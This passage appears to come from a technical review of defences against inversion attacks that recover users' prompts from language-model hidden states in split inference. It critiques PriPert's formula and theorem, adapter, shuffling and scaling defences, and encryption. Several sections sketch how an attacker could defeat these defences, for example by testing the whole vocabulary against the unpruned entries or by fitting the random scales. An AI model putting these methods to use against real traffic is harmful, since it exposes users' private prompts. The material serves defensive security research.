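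They also tested two defences on Qwen3-8B against other attacks. Zeroing the half of the entries with the smallest absolute values reduced the average of precision and recall to 96.6% for ActInv, 95.6% for Qu and colleagues' attack, 82.0% for TBS and 18.6% for the classifier. When they added noise of 0.1, on prompts cut to a tenth of their length, SipIt and ActInv both scored about 90.6%.

### The Perturbation Amplification Factor

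To find out why noise protects so little, Fan and colleagues looked for layers that make an attacker's errors grow. Let $J$ be a layer's matrix of derivatives. A small change $\delta$ in the layer's output then corresponds to a change $\Delta$ in its input, with $\delta \approx \Delta J$. A layer resists inversion if a small $\delta$ corresponds to a large $\Delta$. The Perturbation Amplification Factor (PAF) is meant to measure this growth, averaged over random $\delta$:

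$$\text{PAF} = \mathbb{E}_\delta \sum_i \left| \frac{\lVert J \rVert_2 \cos\theta_i}{\sqrt{\rho_i + 1}} \right|,$$

where $\rho_i$ are the eigenvalues of $JJ^\top$ and $\theta_i$ is the angle between $\delta J^\top$ and the $i$-th eigenvector.

The formula doesn't measure this growth. For a layer with one input, one output and slope $j$, undoing the layer multiplies a small error by $1/j$, but the formula gives $j/\sqrt{j^2+1}$.

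| Slope of the layer | True growth of an error | PAF |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.00 |

The factor rises where the true growth falls. The derivation should divide by each eigenvalue, but it divides by the square root instead. Adding 1 also hides the growth in nearly flat layers.

A sigmoid's slope is never above 1/4, so inverting it makes a small error at least four times as large. Fan and colleagues nevertheless report low factors for the sigmoid activation and call it particularly prone to leaks, so the published values look wrong in the same way.

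This could also explain why bypassing layers gave negative correlations between PAF and ROUGE-L, although Fan and colleagues had predicted positive ones. If PAF tracks how strongly a layer magnifies its input, negative correlations would be expected, because removing a layer that magnifies strongly brings different inputs' states closer together. The negative signs may still be misprints, because the caption gives the range as 0 to 1.

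### PriPert

Fan and colleagues' own defence, PriPert, aims to prune the hidden-state entries that matter most for inversion, and doesn't use the PAF formula. The client finds these entries by using the derivatives of its layers to estimate which changes to the hidden state would move the recovered input furthest. But the printed rule keeps the highest-ranked entries and zeroes the rest, which does the opposite, so anyone implementing PriPert should check which version gives the published results.

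The table compares PriPert with ordinary pruning of the smallest entries, again on AlpacaEval.

| Model | Share pruned | Precision, ordinary | Precision, PriPert | Score, ordinary | Score, PriPert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50% | 92.9% | 37.3% | 2.36 | 2.92 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 70% | 69.6% | 18.0% | 1.84 | 2.63 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 90% | 27.8% | 3.5% | 1.62 | 2.34 |
| Falcon3-1B | 50% | 94.3% | 58.5% | 0.89 | 1.19 |
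| Falcon3-1B | 70% | 88.4% | 32.6% | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Falcon3-1B | 90% | 34.4% | 7.1% | 0.53 | 0.48 |

On Qwen3-0.6B, PriPert was better on both counts. There is no undefended score to compare with, but noise of 0.0001 should change almost nothing, so the model's score of 3.16 with that noise can serve as a baseline. Pruning 70% with PriPert lowered the score by about half a point out of 4. Most of the loss was in substance, with completeness falling from 2.01 to 1.26, while clarity and style stayed around 3.5. On Falcon3-1B, the same setting lowered the average score from 2.47 to 0.89, which makes PriPert hard to recommend for that model.

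PriPert took 4.4 seconds per thousand tokens on an RTX 4090, compared with about one second for noise or ordinary pruning. Protecting only names and other private terms reduced PriPert's time to 1.2 seconds. However, Fan and colleagues used GPT-5 to identify those terms. A client would need a local model for this step, because sending the prompt to GPT-5 would disclose it.

### Moving the vector far enough

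Fan and colleagues support PriPert with a theorem about an attacker who finds the input vector that exactly reproduces the altered states and projects it to the nearest token. According to the theorem, if the perturbation budget is large enough, the distance from this vector to the right embedding is more than half the distance from that embedding to the nearest other token, so projection can't return the right token.

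The conclusion is false. Suppose two tokens are at 0 and 1, and the correct one is at 0. A displacement from 0 to −10 is twenty times half the distance between them, but −10 is still closer to 0 than to 1. A displacement below half the distance guarantees recovery, but a larger one guarantees failure only if it points towards another token. The proof mistakenly treats a lower bound on the distance to the other token as an upper bound.

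The first part of the proof has a similar problem. It shows that $\lVert\delta\rVert \le C\lVert\Delta\rVert$ for a constant $C$, and that $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is at most the budget $\mu$. It then concludes that $\mu \le C\lVert\Delta\rVert$, which follows only if the client uses the whole budget. Requiring $\lVert\delta\rVert = \mu$ easily fixes this. The second error is harder to fix because PriPert makes the displacement long without steering it towards a wrong token.

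### An attacker who ignores the pruned entries

Cosine distance penalises the right input when the client sets part of the hidden state to zero. Fan and colleagues consider it insensitive to zeros, and for that reason call ActInv, which uses it, an adaptive attack. Suppose the true state is (3, 4, 5) and the client sends (3, 4, 0). A wrong input with the state (3, 4, 0) has a cosine distance of zero, while the right input has a distance of 0.29, so the search moves away from the right input. An attacker who knows about the pruning would leave the zeroed positions out of both vectors.

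Discrete checks make this much more powerful. PriPert alters the states after the client's last block, so the entries it leaves in place are exact. If the attacker has the right prefix, the right token reproduces all of these entries, apart from rounding. In the toy model used earlier for token-by-token recovery, the state at position 2 was (1, 3), and the candidates' states were (4, 0), (1, 3) and (4, 3). If the client zeroes the 3, the remaining 1 still identifies the token. If it zeroes the 1, the remaining 3 matches both the second and third candidates.

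Such ties should almost never happen in a real model. Qwen3-0.6B has 1,024 entries per state, so pruning 90% leaves about 100. At 16 bits each, they hold about 1,600 bits, far more than the roughly 17 needed to identify a token. An attacker who tests the whole vocabulary on these entries should recover nearly every prompt. This would take a few minutes per short prompt on Qwen3-8B at the depth Fan and colleagues tested, based on the estimate in the previous section.

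Nobody has published this test. Fan and colleagues tested PriPert against Qu and colleagues' attack, which uses discrete checks. On Qwen3-8B, 50% pruning reduced the attack's score to 46.1%. TBS, which has no checks, scored 44.9%. But Qu and colleagues' attack checks at most 20 candidates, ten of them near the displaced vector, and includes the zeroed entries when it computes distance. Fan and colleagues didn't test PriPert against SipIt.

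### Defences tested against new attackers

A defence trained against one attacker may hide information only from that attacker. Noorbakhsh and colleagues show this with adapters, small trainable modules on the client's side. Adapters that added a learned correction to each state cut the accuracy of the classifier they were trained against to about 50%, but a new classifier trained on the altered states recovered over 85% of tokens. Noorbakhsh and colleagues also prove that adding a correction can't remove information if the corrections for any two different states differ by less than the states do. The same condition makes a residual block injective.

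Their own adapters replace the state instead of correcting it. After each of the client's four layers, an adapter compresses the 4,096 numbers at every position to as few as 256, then expands them again. Training alternates between a classifier, which learns to recover the tokens, and the adapters, which learn to prevent this while keeping the model's predictions accurate.

The table shows token accuracy and perplexity on Llama-2-7B. Perplexity here measures how well the model predicts the next token in real text. Noorbakhsh and colleagues added the noise at every client-side layer.

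| Defence | Airline reviews | Medical text | Legal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% / 33 | 85.1% / 17 | 94.7% / 10 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 76.4% / 46 | 68.7% / 21 | 89.4% / 12 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.5 | 17.2% / 2,537 | 26.7% / 4,222 | 56.2% / 903 |
| Laplace noise, 0.1 | 64.9% / 75 | 61.1% / 32 | 85.8% / 17 |
| Adapters, figures in their comparison | 50.8% / 90 | 51.0% / 60 | 51.2% / 12 |
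| Adapters, new classifier | 63.4% / 90 | 53.7% / 60 | 53.8% / 12 |

The comparison is described as using a new classifier throughout, but its figures for the adapters match those that another table attributes to the classifier from training. The last row gives the other table's results for a new classifier. By those results, the adapters are no better than Laplace noise on airline reviews but clearly better on legal text, where they protect far more at a lower perplexity.

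Although one of the attackers' classifiers was trained with full knowledge of the adapters' weights, testing every possible token at each position might do much better. The adapters are deterministic, so the right token after the right prefix still reproduces the observed state. At 16 bits per number, 256 numbers hold 4,096 bits, while a Llama-2 token needs 15. The paper's theoretical limit on recovery is therefore above 100% at this setting and doesn't exclude any recovery rate.

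Politis and Pappas tested a fixed random projection of the hidden states in GPT-2. An attacker who didn't know about the projection did worse than guessing the most common token, but an attacker who knew the projection could include it in the search. The projection also largely prevented the model from learning during fine-tuning. The final loss was about 7.6, compared with 4.4 without the projection.

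Hidden shuffles can fail for a similar reason. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes an attack on KV-Cloak, which disguises a key-value cache partly by shuffling blocks of $b$ rows. A block has $b!$ possible orders, but if all rows except one are identical, only $b$ of those orders look different. The attacker sends a prompt made of a repeated token and uses the result to work out how to undo the disguise. On eleven models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the attack recovered every token, but not their order. It also identified sensitive values correctly 97.5% of the time.

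### Scaling without changing direction

In Ye, Luo and colleagues' defence, the client runs ten layers and divides each position's state by a random number after each of the first nine, then multiplies by a constant at the end. Each block normalises its input, so dividing the state doesn't change the correction the block adds, but it does shrink the state to which the correction is added. In Llama-3-8B, the random numbers lie between 1 and 1.2. Over nine layers, the divisions shrink the original embedding's contribution by a factor of about 2.4, so the non-linear corrections dominate.

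With the defence, a gradient attack reached a ROUGE-L of between 0.39 and 0.49 on the five models tested. Without it, the attack had reached 0.91 on a short passage through ten layers of Llama-3-8B. The defence lowered scores on a maths test by two to eight percentage points and on a coding test by four to seven. Adding noise to the embeddings did much more damage, cutting Llama-3-8B's maths score from 77.8% to 2%, and barely protected the prompt. But a reconstruction with a ROUGE-L near 0.5 still reveals a lot. One that scored 0.53 made it clear that the passage was about the Indianapolis motor speedway museum.

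An attacker doesn't need to guess the random scales, which the defence's designers believe is impossible because the client draws new ones for every token, layer and request. Each position has nine unknown scales and thousands of observed numbers, so the attacker could optimise the scales for each candidate token. The right token would fit the observed numbers almost perfectly with the right scales, while a wrong one probably wouldn't fit with any. This is the most important test to run on the defence, though it would take more computation than an ordinary discrete check.

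### Dividing or encrypting the prompt

Cascade, the scheme from *Hidden No More*, divides the prompt's positions among several machines, so it withholds states instead of altering them. It doesn't require noise, so it needn't make the answers worse, but the user has to trust the machines' operators not to pool their states.

Encryption removes the need for such trust, but it makes inference much slower. Luo, Yu and Xiao cite a method that takes 14 minutes to produce one token with Llama-7B, about 840 times as long as normal. At that rate, a 200-token reply would take nearly two days. Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it can't read, is 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than ordinary inference for a full language model, according to *LLM-Redactor* (2026).

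*PermLLM* (2024) reduces the time to three seconds per token on a 6-billion-parameter model, or ten minutes for the same reply, but it relies on the shuffling that Thomas and colleagues broke. Dong and colleagues suggest protected hardware as a measure providers can adopt now. This hardware runs the model on readable data inside an isolated part of the processor, so the layers receive exact states and the answers stay the same. The protection ends if the provider moves the states or the key-value cache out of that part in readable form.
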